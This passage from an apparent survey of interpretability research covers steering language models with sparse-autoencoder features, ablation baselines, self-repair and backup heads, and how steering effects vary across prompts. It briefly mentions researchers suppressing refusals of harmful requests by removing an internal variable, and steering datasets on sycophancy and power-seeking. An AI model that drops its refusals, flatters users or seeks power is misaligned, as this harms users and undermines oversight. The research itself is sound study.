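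Some labels were wrong. A feature in layer 29 labelled "references to coffee" responded to the letters "coff", including those in "coffin". When its strength was set to −20, the model completed a sentence about a funeral with "casket" instead of "coffin". Another feature, labelled as references to drinks such as wine and coffee, was inactive on the word "coffee" alone but active on "cup of poison". A label based on a few examples can omit this dependence on context, and clamping the feature then changes something other than the labelled concept.

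### Clamping compared with adding

Clamping a feature differs from adding a constant to it only where the feature is already active, and a feature for a landmark is inactive on nearly all text. Clamping at 10 times the natural maximum adds an almost constant amount, between 9 and 10 times the maximum, on any token whose activation is within the natural range. Clamping at 2 times the maximum adds between 1 and 2 times the maximum, so the choice of method matters more. The similarity between the methods at high values may be why Anthropic could describe the bias experiments as adding a constant while referring readers for details to the earlier paper, which used clamping.

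An open-source imitation of Golden Gate Claude compared the two methods at a setting of about 2. The experimenter chose a feature for the Eiffel Tower at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with a highest natural value of 4.77. A judge model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for mentioning the tower, for following the user's instruction and for fluency. The overall score for an answer was the harmonic mean of the three:

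overall = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer's overall score is zero if any of its three scores is zero, so an answer that only repeats "Eiffel" gets no credit.

The first sweep added the feature's direction at a range of strengths, using 50 prompts. At low strengths, the model behaved normally and never mentioned the tower. In a narrow middle range, mentions increased while fluency and instruction-following fell rather abruptly. At higher strengths, mentions declined too, and the model wrote strings such as "E E E E".

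The best strength was about half the typical length of an activation at that layer. Adding a vector of this size turns the activation by about 27 degrees if the two are roughly at right angles. Strengths above 20, about four times the feature's natural maximum, nearly always produced gibberish, although Anthropic had used ten times the maximum for its Golden Gate Bridge feature. The results may differ because a multiple of the natural maximum does not depend on the length of the activation being changed.

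The narrow middle range also depended on the prompt. At a strength of 8, the model described itself as a large metal structure when asked who it was, but its response to a request for business ideas showed no obvious effect. At 11, its business ideas included the Eiffel Tower, but its answer about who it was was gibberish.

At the best strength, answers to 400 further prompts averaged 1.03 for mentioning the tower, 1.35 for following the instruction and 0.78 for fluency. The average overall score was 0.44. The lowest overall score above zero is 1, so at least 56 per cent of the answers must have scored zero on at least one of the three criteria. An unsteered model whose system prompt told it to mention the tower averaged 1.67.

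Clamping the feature at the same strength increased mentions of the tower without reducing the other scores. The experimenter suggests that clamping may counteract other features that suppress the concept. It may also prevent overshoot. Once the model has mentioned the tower, the feature is already active, so adding the full amount could push the activation past the useful range. If the clamp set the feature's own value, a stronger push is unlikely to explain the improvement, because that value cannot be negative and clamping at c therefore never adds more than c times the direction.

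Clamping's advantage over adding may not carry over to other models, since earlier experiments on Google's Gemma models found clamping less effective. In the Eiffel Tower experiment, lowering the sampling temperature, which favours the more likely tokens, and penalising repeated tokens also made the answers more fluent.

### Detecting a concept and producing it

A feature's activation on a text poorly predicts its effect on the output. Templeton and colleagues ablated features on two prompts and compared each feature's activation with the resulting change in the output. The correlation was only 0.12, compared with about 0.81 for a gradient-based estimate of each feature's effect.

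*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) explains the gap by distinguishing input features, which detect patterns in the text so far, from output features, which promote particular next tokens. It gives an example of each from Gemma 2. A feature in layer 8 responds to the word "primary". At high strength, it made the model write "school" repeatedly, with an occasional "primary", as if continuing from the word "primary". A feature in layer 22 promotes "hair". At a suitable strength, the model continued "She saw" with a description of a girl in the crowd whose hair was a mess.

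Later layers use an input feature as information about the current word, so turning it up changes what the model continues from. An output feature affects what the model writes next more directly. Some features do both, and turning up one whose main token was "contact" made the model write "lenses" repeatedly.

To measure the two roles, Arad and colleagues multiply the feature's direction by the unembedding matrix, after normalising it, and take the 20 tokens with the highest scores. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that appear in this list. For the output score, they turn the feature up while the model reads the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measure

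P = (1 − r/V) × p

Here p is the probability of the highest-ranked token from the list, r is its rank and V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The output score is the change in P when the feature is turned up. For a token near the top of the ranking, this is almost the same as the change in its probability. The "primary" feature had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005, while the "hair" feature had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81.

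In a random sample of 100 features per layer, features in the first half of the model mostly had high input scores and near-zero output scores. The pattern was reversed in the last third. Features in between tended to score low on both, although Ronge and colleagues found that middle layers were best for steering Llama. A feature with a low output score may still have an effect, because a feature for an abstract topic can influence many different words without strongly promoting any one.

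About 60 per cent of features had output scores below 0.01, and removing them made steering more successful. With a threshold of 0.9, the average number of listed tokens in a short continuation rose from 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4. This test is partly circular, because it uses the same 20 tokens to calculate the output score and to measure success.

### Comparisons with prompts and training

A benchmark with an outside judge is a better test. *AxBench* (2025), by Wu and colleagues, introduced the three-part score used in the Eiffel Tower experiment. It compares SAE features with prompting and with several methods that learn from examples of each concept. LoRA trains small additions to the model's weights, while LoReFT and ReFT-r1 train changes to its activations. Another method steers with a difference between average activations. The table shows average overall scores for Gemma 2 9B, out of a maximum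 of 2. The last two rows show results from Arad and colleagues.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Difference of averages | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE features, *AxBench* | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

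The original SAE scores are very low. An average of 0.191 means that at least four in five answers scored zero on at least one of the three criteria. With the output filter, SAE features nearly matched LoRA at layer 20 and beat ReFT-r1 at layer 31, but still scored at most about half as high as prompting.

The nearly threefold gain that Arad and colleagues describe is relative to the scores in *AxBench*. Compared with their own unfiltered results, the filter multiplied the score by about 1.9 at layer 20 and only 1.2 at layer 31. The rest of the gain came from other differences between the experiments, possibly including the choice of instructions and variation in the judge. Each feature in the benchmark is also paired with a concept, so removing weak features removes their concepts too, whereas the other methods had to handle every concept. The filtered scores therefore measure how well steering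 works when a suitable feature exists, and there may not be one for the concept a developer needs.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) make a similar case for SAE features but select them differently. They labelled features using posts from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer network where users tag each post by subject. For example, they labelled a feature "baseball" if it was active on most posts with that tag and on few others. They then removed features with output scores below 0.001 and kept up to 50 of the best matches.

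They clamped each feature at 20 strengths from 100 to 575, preserving the error term as Templeton and colleagues had done. Unlike *AxBench*, which used one strength for all features, they chose a strength for each feature and tested it on answers not used to choose it. On Gemma 2 9B, clamping scored close to LoRA but below prompting. Like the filtered results, these results apply to concepts for which the autoencoder had a good feature.

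Jørgensen and Hansen consider the comparison with prompting somewhat unfair, because developers train these models to follow instructions. It is still the relevant comparison for a developer who only wants the model to mention baseball. Clamping is more useful when no instruction produces the behaviour, or when a researcher wants to find out what a feature does.

Selecting only the single best feature may also waste information. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that features chosen only by their statistical association with a behaviour steer suboptimally across several methods and tasks. Features that point in nearly the same direction as a classifier for the behaviour tend to steer about equally well, so when an autoencoder has split one concept into several related features, the paper suggests including them. The gain may be small,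 however. In the Eiffel Tower experiment, steering with eight features across four layers was only marginally better than using one.

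## What does removing a component reveal, and what does it miss?

Ablating a feature tests whether the model's existing behaviour depends on it, while clamping the feature at a high value tests what it can make the model do. The two tests can give different results because a feature that can change the output may contribute almost nothing to it on a given prompt.

### Choosing a replacement value

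Suppose a number inside a model is 9 when the subject of a sentence is singular and 7 when it is plural, and both kinds of sentence are equally common. An experimenter wants to know whether the model uses this number to choose between "is" and "are". The table lists four ways to ablate the number when the subject is singular.

| Method | New value | What the result estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | The output if the component had contributed nothing |
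| Mean ablation | 8 | The output if the component had made its average contribution whatever the input |
| Resampling | 9 or 7, at random | The output if the component had processed some other sentence |
| Counterfactual ablation | 7 | The output if the component had processed the same sentence with a plural subject |

Zero ablation moves the number by 9, although singular and plural sentences differ by only 2. If the model then writes the wrong verb, the cause may be the loss of the number's usual level and not the loss of information about the subject. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) separates the two by writing a component's value as an average plus a deviation that depends on the input x:

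z(x) = μ + δ(x)

In the example, μ is 8 and δ is +1 or −1. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only δ. *Circuit Breaking* (2023) points out that a zero can also be so unusual that it acts as a strong signal to later layers. Mean ablation comes closer to withholding information, because the mean is the natural estimate for someone who has not seen the input.

Mean ablation and resampling remove only the information that varies across the reference texts, as Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) explain in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*. If every reference text is in English, a component that marks text as English has the same value on all of them, so neither method changes it. This helps an experimenter who wants to isolate one narrow task, but it makes the result hard to interpret without knowing the reference set.

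Both methods also have smaller drawbacks. The mean may be a value that never occurs, like the 8 in the example. Resampling uses only values that do occur, but it is noisy, and half of the draws in the example would leave the number at 9. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, instead use the constant that does the least damage to the model's predictions, so any damage that remains cannot be due to a badly chosen constant.

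Zero ablation is still a reasonable way to test whether a model can do without a component. *Thinking Sparks!* uses it on attention heads, the separate units in an attention block, and treats a large effect only as evidence that the model needs the head. Repeating an experiment with a second baseline is an easy check, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reruns its zero-ablation experiments with means instead of zeros.

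### A strong control that ablation misses

Suppose that the probability of some behaviour depends on an internal variable x in this way:

p = σ(10(x − 0.5))

x is 0.2 on nine prompts in ten and 0.8 on the rest, so its mean is 0.26. An experimenter ablates x on a prompt where it is 0.2.

| Value of x | Probability | Change | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (zero ablation) | 0.007 | −0.04 | −5 |
| 0.2 (natural value) | 0.047 | | −3 |
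| 0.26 (mean ablation) | 0.083 | +0.04 | −2.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | +0.45 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.953 | +0.91 | 3 |

Removing x changes the probability by about 0.04, while raising x to 0.8 changes it by about 0.91, some 22 times as much. Ranking variables by the effect of ablating them would therefore put x near the bottom. Mean ablation does no better. Resampling x would raise the probability by 0.91 in one draw in ten and otherwise leave it unchanged, so a handful of draws could easily miss the effect.

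The log-odds are less misleading because they change in proportion to the change in x, falling by 2 when the experimenter removes x and rising by 6 when x goes up to 0.8. An experimenter who can only ablate should therefore measure log-odds where possible and include prompts on which the variable is high. On a prompt where x is 0.8, for example, zero ablation lowers the probability by 0.95.

Ablating an SAE feature on a token where it is inactive changes nothing, even if clamping the feature at a high value would make it dominate the model's replies.

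Shortcuts for estimating ablation effects have the same problem. Running a separate ablation for every feature is slow, so researchers often estimate each effect by multiplying the slope of the output at the natural value by the distance to the new value. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager et al., 2025) describes this method and another that averages the slope at ten points between the two values. In the example, the slope at x = 0.2 is about 0.45, so the first method gives a rise of 0.27 when x goes from 0.2 to 0.8, less than a third of the true rise. The second method gives 0.90. It is more accurate because it samples intermediate values, as a response curve does.

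### Values a model needs but hardly varies

Ablation can also make a variable look like a more informative control than it is. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, studied a few numbers in the residual stream that are thousands of times larger than the rest. When Llama 2 7B reads a short sentence, each layer's output contains about 40,000 numbers, and at most four of them are massive. The largest averages about 2,557, while a typical number in the output is about 0.2 in size. The massive numbers always occur in the same two positions of the vector, at the first token and the first full stop or line break.

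When Sun and colleagues set these few massive values to zero at the layer where they first appear, the model's perplexity on ordinary text became infinite. Its average accuracy on five question-answering tests fell from 69 to 37 per cent, about the level of guessing. Zeroing the same number of ordinary values had no such effect. But when the researchers fixed the massive values at their averages over 100 other texts, perplexity stayed at 5.47 and accuracy changed by 0.01 percentage points.

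Fixing the largest value at its mean usually moves it by no more than 141, its standard deviation across texts, while zeroing it moves it by 18 standard deviations. Together, the two interventions show that the model needs the value to be large but makes little use of its small variations from text to text. Sun and colleagues compare it to a bias term, a constant that a network adds regardless of its input. Later attention blocks attend heavily to the tokens that carry massive values, and this adds much the same vector to the output for every token.

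The experiments do not determine the shape of the response curve between zero and 2,557, but they rule out the possibility that the model ordinarily uses the value as a graded signal about the text.

Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on many more models in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text for six of these models.

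| Model | Original | Set to zero | Set to mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 4.99 | 26,200,000 | 4.99 |
| Llama 2 7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| Falcon 7B | 10.89 | 110 | 10.89 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Falcon 2 11B | 4.91 | 5.28 | 4.91 |
| Phi-4 14B | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |

Setting the values to their means is harmless in every model, but the damage from zeroing them ranges from slight to catastrophic. Owen and colleagues found no clear way to predict which models zeroing would badly damage. Size does not explain the difference, and neither does model family, since zeroing raised perplexity from 6.9 to 172 in Gemma 3 4B but only from 5.49 to 5.52 in Gemma 3 12B.

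The Mistral figure also suggests that a zero can itself act as a signal, as *Circuit Breaking* warns. A model that gave every token the same probability would have a perplexity equal to its vocabulary size, which is in the tens of thousands. A perplexity of 26 million means that the ablated model assigns high probability to the wrong tokens.

### When the rest of the network responds

A network can still produce the same output after an ablation because later components change what they do. Researchers call this self-repair. To detect it, they compare the effect of ablating a component with the component's direct effect, the amount its output adds to a token's score if everything else in the network stays fixed.

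McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, made this comparison in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. The prompts were about 1,200 unfinished factual statements, including one about the sport Honus Wagner played professionally (baseball). The researchers replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output on other prompts. For most layers and prompts, this ablation did less harm than the layer's direct effect implied. They had expected it to do at least as much, since it might also disrupt later layers.

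The drop in score after removing an attention layer can understate that layer's contribution, for two reasons. When one attention layer was removed, a later one sometimes contributed more to the answer than before. The late multi-layer perceptrons, which normally lower the score of the top-ranked token, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where the response was strongest, these two changes together restored about 70 per cent of the lost score. At that rate, removing a layer that adds 10 to the right answer's score would lower the score by only 3.

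Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same thing in single attention heads and on ordinary text. They define

self-repair = change in the token's score − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's score, but ablating the head lowers that score by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed some self-repair on average, but the amount varied greatly between tokens. On some tokens, the correct token's score rose after the ablation.

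Part of this comes from the normalisation before the final scores, the same step through which entropy neurons act. Removing a head's output usually makes the final vector shorter, so the model divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. For a head in the last layer of a model with no later components to respond,

change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

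where S and S′ are the divisors before and after the ablation. Suppose the original score is 15, the head's direct effect falls by 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The change in score is then 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. A shift of 2 per cent in the divisor has hidden more than half of what the head contributed.

Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that normalisation makes up for about 30 per cent of a removed head's direct effect in many layers. This compensation also depends on the baseline used to replace the head's output. Among the tokens where one head of a small Pythia model had its largest direct effects, the normalisation divisor shrank for 91 per cent under resampling, 99 per cent under mean ablation and all of them under zero ablation. Rushing and Nanda therefore recommend avoiding zero ablation or holding the divisor fixed.

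A small number of neurons account for much of the remaining compensation. Suppose a head adds 1 to a token's score and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response. Removing the head also stops the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. In Llama 7B, the most important such neuron made up for at least a tenth of one head's direct effect in over 40 per cent of the cases they examined. But the neurons differed between prompts. In the small Pythia model, no neuron was among the top ten for more than 16 per cent of tokens.

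Normalisation and anti-erasure can both occur without another component taking over the function of the removed one. "Repair" may therefore be the wrong word for much of what these experiments measure, though the effect still distorts the result of an ablation.

### Finding the backups

The best-studied case of something like a real backup comes from GPT-2 Small. Given a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", not "John". Earlier researchers had identified three attention heads that copy the right name to the output, and eight others that seem to do so when the first three are missing. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, report that the right name normally scores 2.57 higher than the wrong one. Ablating the three main heads changes this gap by only 0.28. Ablating all eleven does 1.9 times as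 much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

Ranking heads by the effect of ablating each one alone therefore undervalues both groups. Others compensate for the main heads, and the backups have little to do while the main heads are present. Gong and colleagues instead score each candidate by how much its effect grows once the main heads are gone:

score = (effect of ablating it without the main heads) − (effect of ablating it with them)

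When one of the eight known backups and one of the other heads are picked at random, this score ranks the backup higher 94% of the time. The best method that uses only the intact model does so 67% of the time, and guessing would do so 50% of the time.

A large disturbance might make the same heads compensate whatever its source. To test this, Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads whose removal did about as much damage as removing the main heads and changed the output by a similar amount. The score then identified the backups with a success rate of only 0.40. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) similarly finds that compensation in an image model depends on what the removed block had computed. It used replacement vectors of the same size that were unrelated to that computation.

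### Does a backup switch on?

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) tested whether backup components switch on or were responding by degrees all along. They asked four instruction-tuned models whether short factual statements were true, using pairs of statements that differ only in the fact they assert. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. They set those neurons to values between those they take on the two statements in a pair, and measured how later components responded.

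They describe every replacement value v as a dose λ:

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

Here m is the average of the two natural values, and Δ is the partner statement's value minus the present statement's. A dose of 1 leaves the neuron's value unchanged, 0 sets it to m, and −1 sets it to the partner's value.

The usual baselines can miss this range badly, as the singular and plural example shows. On a singular sentence, m is 8 and Δ is 7 − 9 = −2. Mean ablation gives a dose of 0, as intended, and resampling gives 1 or −1. But zero ablation gives −8 on a singular sentence, pushing it far towards "plural", and +8 on a plural one, exaggerating the plural signal, though the experimenter meant to remove the signal from both. Even mean ablation can go wrong when a pair's two values are close together, because Δ is then small. In the data of Ahmad and colleagues, it produced doses as large as 5.1.

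Between doses of −1 and 1, most of the later components responded in nearly a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

E is how much the component supports the correct verdict, "own" is the part of E that does not depend on the dosed neurons, and γ is the slope of E against the dose. Suppose own is 0.5 and γ is −1.5. With nothing changed (a dose of 1), E is −1, so the component works against the correct verdict. At a dose of 0 it supports the verdict by 0.5, and at −1 by 2. An ordinary ablation would show only the change from −1 to 0.5, which looks as if the component had started compensating for the removed neurons.

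The researchers fitted a line to each later component's response at doses 1, 0 and −1. Of the 81 components that the dosed neurons could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. The lines predicted the responses at ½ and −½ with a typical error of 9 per cent of the component's range. If a component switched on at a threshold, its response should have been flat on one side of that threshold, and few looked like that. Beyond −1, the response levelled off.

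This is good evidence of graded compensation, but only for one task with a one-word answer. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that five doses cannot rule out a gentle curve. They also chose components whose output weights favour or suppress words about truth and falsity. In the name-copying task in GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten heads they could reach followed a line with a negative slope, and they conclude that the backups there were already active in the intact model. Gong and colleagues describe these backups as dormant, but their score compares two states and cannot settle which description is right. Ahmad and colleagues leave open the possibility that some components elsewhere switch on only after an ablation.

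*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removes, one by one, ten heads in Pythia-410M that retrieve information from earlier in the text. As more heads are removed, the backup response increases, and the heads that normally suppress copied words do so less, until the suppression has almost disappeared by the tenth removal. This is consistent with a graded response, though each step removes a whole head rather than changing the setting of one variable.

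In the same experiments, when the researchers cut only the direct connection from the removed heads to selected later ones, the backup heads barely responded, and the suppressing heads became more helpful to the answer than before. The effect of removing a head must therefore reach the backups partly by other routes.

### Features for known and unknown names

When asked about people they have no information about, language models often invent facts and sometimes decline to answer. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found some SAE features in Gemma 2 that are active on the names of people, films and places the model can give facts about, and others that are active on names it can't. Turning up an "unknown" feature made the chat version of the model decline questions about well-known names. When a "known" feature was turned up, the model was more likely to answer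 questions about unfamiliar names, and it made up the answers.

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes a similar arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that lead the model to decline are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. The model answers basketball when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but says it doesn't know when asked about Michael Batkin, an invented name. When the researchers suppressed the features for familiar names, the model declined the question about Jordan. When they activated those features on the question about Batkin, it made up an answer.

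The effect of an ablation also depends on the prompt. On the question about Jordan, the features for declining to answer are already suppressed, so setting them to zero should do very little. On the question about Batkin, the same ablation removes the features that keep the model from inventing an answer.

The main results do not establish that these features act as a switch between answering and declining. They compare an unmodified model with a strongly changed one, and the share of questions that a model declines could rise steadily in between. Familiarity comes in degrees, and a name can be familiar when the fact in question is not. When Anthropic asked the model for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. Testing names of varying fame, with the features set to varying strengths, would show whether there is a threshold. The same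 uncertainty applies to refusals of harmful requests, which researchers have also suppressed by removing an internal variable.

### Removing an unwanted cue

When a developer wants a model to ignore a piece of information altogether, two settings are enough. Marks and colleagues tested this on a classifier that labels short biographies as belonging to a professor or a nurse. They trained it only on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so that gender predicted the right answer perfectly. The classifier relied mostly on gender.

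They then used the gradient-based estimates described earlier to list the SAE features that contributed most to the classifier's decisions. A person read sample texts that activated each feature and judged whether the feature was related to the profession. In a classifier built on Pythia-70M, 55 of the 67 features seemed irrelevant, and many of them concerned gendered language. The researchers set those 55 to zero. In a larger classifier built on Gemma 2 2B, they removed 43 of 46 features.

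The test set contained equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. In the table, "gender" is how often the classifier's output matches the person's gender, so 50 per cent means gender no longer influences the output. "Worst group" is the classifier's lowest accuracy among the four groups.

| Classifier | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Pythia: worst group | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender | Gemma: worst group |
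|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 67.7 | 81.9 | 18.2 |
| Random features removed | 61.8 | 87.5 | 24.4 | 67.3 | 82.3 | 18.0 |
| Irrelevant features removed | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 51.5 | 50.0 |
| Removed, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 95.0 | 52.4 | 92.9 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 | 95.0 | 50.6 | 93.1 |

Removing the chosen features almost eliminated the influence of gender, while removing the same number of random features had no effect. In the Gemma classifier, the chosen features also carried some information needed to recognise professions, so removing them raised accuracy only to 76 per cent. Retraining the final step on the original one-sided data raised it to 95 per cent, as good as a classifier trained on balanced data. Retraining didn't restore the bias, even though gender still predicted every answer in the training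 data, evidently because the ablation had left little information about gender for the classifier to use.

Removing neurons did not work as a substitute. Even when Marks and colleagues used the balanced data to choose which 55 neurons to remove, picking those that contributed most to the gender bias, the Pythia classifier's predictions matched gender 73 per cent of the time. The neurons that carried information about gender also carried information about profession.

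Several common objections to ablation are weaker here. Zero is an ordinary value for an SAE feature, so setting features to zero is less likely to put the model in a strange state. Self-repair would have left gender influencing the finished classifier, and the researchers measured that influence directly. They also did not need to know what an intermediate amount of gender information would do. However, someone had to recognise the unwanted features, which was easier with a few dozen features and a familiar bias than it would be for a cue that nobody had thought of.

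## Does the same setting have the same effect on every prompt?

Most published response curves are averages over many prompts, which can hide switches and reversals on individual prompts. This matters in practice because a user sends one prompt at a time.

### One average, two kinds of response

Suppose a researcher steers two models on the same 100 borderline requests, with strengths from 0 to 10. Model A switches from always answering to always refusing at a different strength for each request, with the first switch at 0.1, the second at 0.2, and so on up to 10. In model B, the probability of refusal rises by 0.1 per unit of strength on every request.

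| Strength | Average refusal probability (A and B) | Spread across requests, A | Spread across requests, B | Two replies agree, A | Two replies agree, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0 | 100% | 62.5% |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 100% | 50% |
| 7.5 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0 | 100% | 62.5% |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

The averages are identical, although each request in model A has a refusal probability of either 0 or 1 at every strength. A plot with one line per request shows the difference between the models. A histogram of the probabilities at a strength of 5 also shows it, with a spike at each end for model A and a single spike in the middle for model B. The spread in the table, which is the standard deviation of the probabilities, measures this difference.

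A researcher who can see only the replies has to sample each request more than once to tell the two models apart. With one reply per request, both models refuse about 50 of the 100 requests at a strength of 5. If each request is sampled twice, the two replies always agree in model A but agree only half the time in model B. This test doesn't work with greedy decoding, which gives the same reply every time.

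Real prompts may well fall between these extremes. Suppose each prompt follows the S-shaped curve, with its log-odds rising by a per unit of strength, and the midpoints of the curves are spread around their mean in a bell curve with standard deviation τ. The average is then close to another S-shaped curve with the gentler slope

a′ ≈ a / √(1 + πa²τ²/8)

If a is 10 and τ is 1, a′ is only about 1.6. The probability for each prompt rises from 0.1 to 0.9 over 0.44 units of strength, but the average probability across prompts takes about 2.8 units to rise by the same amount. Bigelow and colleagues fitted their log-odds formula to averages over 100 prompts, so their slopes may understate how steeply individual prompts respond.

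### Smooth curves and cancelled changes

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports an average effect that changes very smoothly with steering strength. The experimenters steered Gemma 3 27B towards high or low confidence on 500 questions that the model could decline to answer. The share of questions it declined fell from 66.5 per cent at the strongest low-confidence setting to 7.0 per cent at the strongest high-confidence one, and the correlation between steering strength and this share was −0.99. But the model either answers a question or declines it, so the curve reflects how many questions have switched between declining and answering. The results are also averaged over layers 30 to 40, which would smooth out any jump that occurs at different strengths in different layers.

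Paired counts, which compare each prompt's unsteered and steered replies, give more information than a change in the average. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026), steering raised the number of abstentions on 400 prompts from 132 to 316, a gain of 46 percentage points. It changed 197 prompts from an answer to an abstention and 13 from an abstention to an answer. Of the 268 prompts that the model had originally answered, 71 did not change to an abstention as intended.

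The opposing changes can also cancel out completely. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) describes attempts to correct a model that fails to flag some hazards. Steering at a strength of 1 corrected six missed hazards but made the model miss six that it had previously caught. At a strength of 5, it corrected 16 and made the model miss 5 that it had caught. On average, steering at a strength of 1 would seem to have no effect, although it changed 12 outcomes. When a model samples its replies at random, some outcomes would change even without steering, so the number of reversals needs to be compared with the number between two unsteered runs.

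### The first systematic study

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, measured the effect of steering on each input separately. They used 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions about behaviours such as sycophancy, power-seeking and willingness to accept new goals. For each dataset, they built a steering vector from 40 per cent of the questions by subtracting one average activation from another, and tested it on another 50 per cent. The models were the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B.

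They steered every test question at seven strengths λ from −1.5 to 1.5. At each strength, they recorded m, the score of the answer that shows the behaviour minus the score of the other answer, which is the log-odds between the two. They then fitted a straight line and called its slope the steerability:

s = Σλm / Σλ²

This short formula for the slope works because the strengths are symmetrical around zero. The slope of the average curve is the average of the individual slopes. A dataset with a steerability of 1 might therefore contain only questions with slopes near 1, or equal numbers of questions with slopes of 3 and −1.

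The slopes varied widely in every dataset, and some were negative. They tended to form one broad cluster in datasets that responded well to steering, but more often formed two in datasets that responded poorly, sometimes on opposite sides of zero. Tan and colleagues report that in several datasets, steering had the opposite of its intended effect on almost half of the questions.

A share near 50 per cent suggests that the vector barely captures the behaviour, since a vector unrelated to the behaviour would also move about half of the questions the wrong way. A negative slope also need not change the answer, since a fall in the log-odds from 5.0 to 4.8 counts as a reversal. The slope measures the direction and size of a response but not its shape, so these results do not establish whether the effect on individual questions is graded.

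### Vectors that pick up the answer format

Some of the reversals came from the format of the questions. The model chose between options labelled A and B, and in many datasets the options were "Yes" and "No". Tan and colleagues randomised which label went with the behaviour so that the labels would cancel out of the steering vector. But steering still worked better towards one label than the other, and the favoured label differed between datasets.

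A simple calculation shows how this could produce two clusters. Suppose each unit of a vector's strength adds 0.5 to the log-odds of the behaviour and 1 to the log-odds of B against A. On questions where B shows the behaviour, the slope is 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. Where A shows it, the slope is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. If the questions are split evenly between the two, the average slope is 0.5, which looks like a modest success, but the vector makes the behaviour less likely on half of them.

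The labels explained much of the variation between questions in some datasets but little in others. Other accidental features of the prompts may explain some of the remaining variation. A researcher can test a suspected feature by grouping the questions by it and comparing the groups' average slopes.

Tan and colleagues also added instructions encouraging or discouraging the behaviour to the prompts. This tests what Woodward calls stability. Datasets that had responded well generally still did. The rank correlation between the old and new slopes was 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen, though the slopes were lower on average.

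### Separation between the contrasting examples

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for properties of the training examples that predict unreliable steering. They used Llama 2 7B and 36 multiple-choice datasets of the same kind, with 250 questions to build each vector and 500 to test it. Steering at a strength of 1 had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of the test questions, ranging from 3 per cent in the best dataset to 50 per cent in the worst.

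Changing the training prompts did little to help. The seven formats tested differed in whether the prompt included an instruction, five worked examples or the answer itself. Vectors from different formats could point in very different directions, with cosine similarities as low as 0.07, but they worked about equally well and tended to fail on the same datasets.

Two properties of the activations did predict success. One is directional agreement. Each pair of contrasting examples has its own difference vector, and the steering vector is the average of these. If the individual differences have a high cosine similarity with their average, the behaviour has a consistent direction. The other property is the separation between the two groups of examples along the steering direction:

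d′ = |μ₊ − μ₋| / √(½(σ₊² + σ₋²))

μ₊ and σ₊ are the mean and standard deviation of the positive examples' positions, and μ₋ and σ₋ are those of the negative examples. If the means are 1 and −1 and both standard deviations are 0.5, d′ is 4 and the groups hardly overlap. If both standard deviations are 2, d′ is 1, and with bell-shaped distributions a random positive example lies further along the direction than a random negative one only 76 per cent of the time. Steering had larger effects and fewer reversals on datasets with high agreement and high separation.

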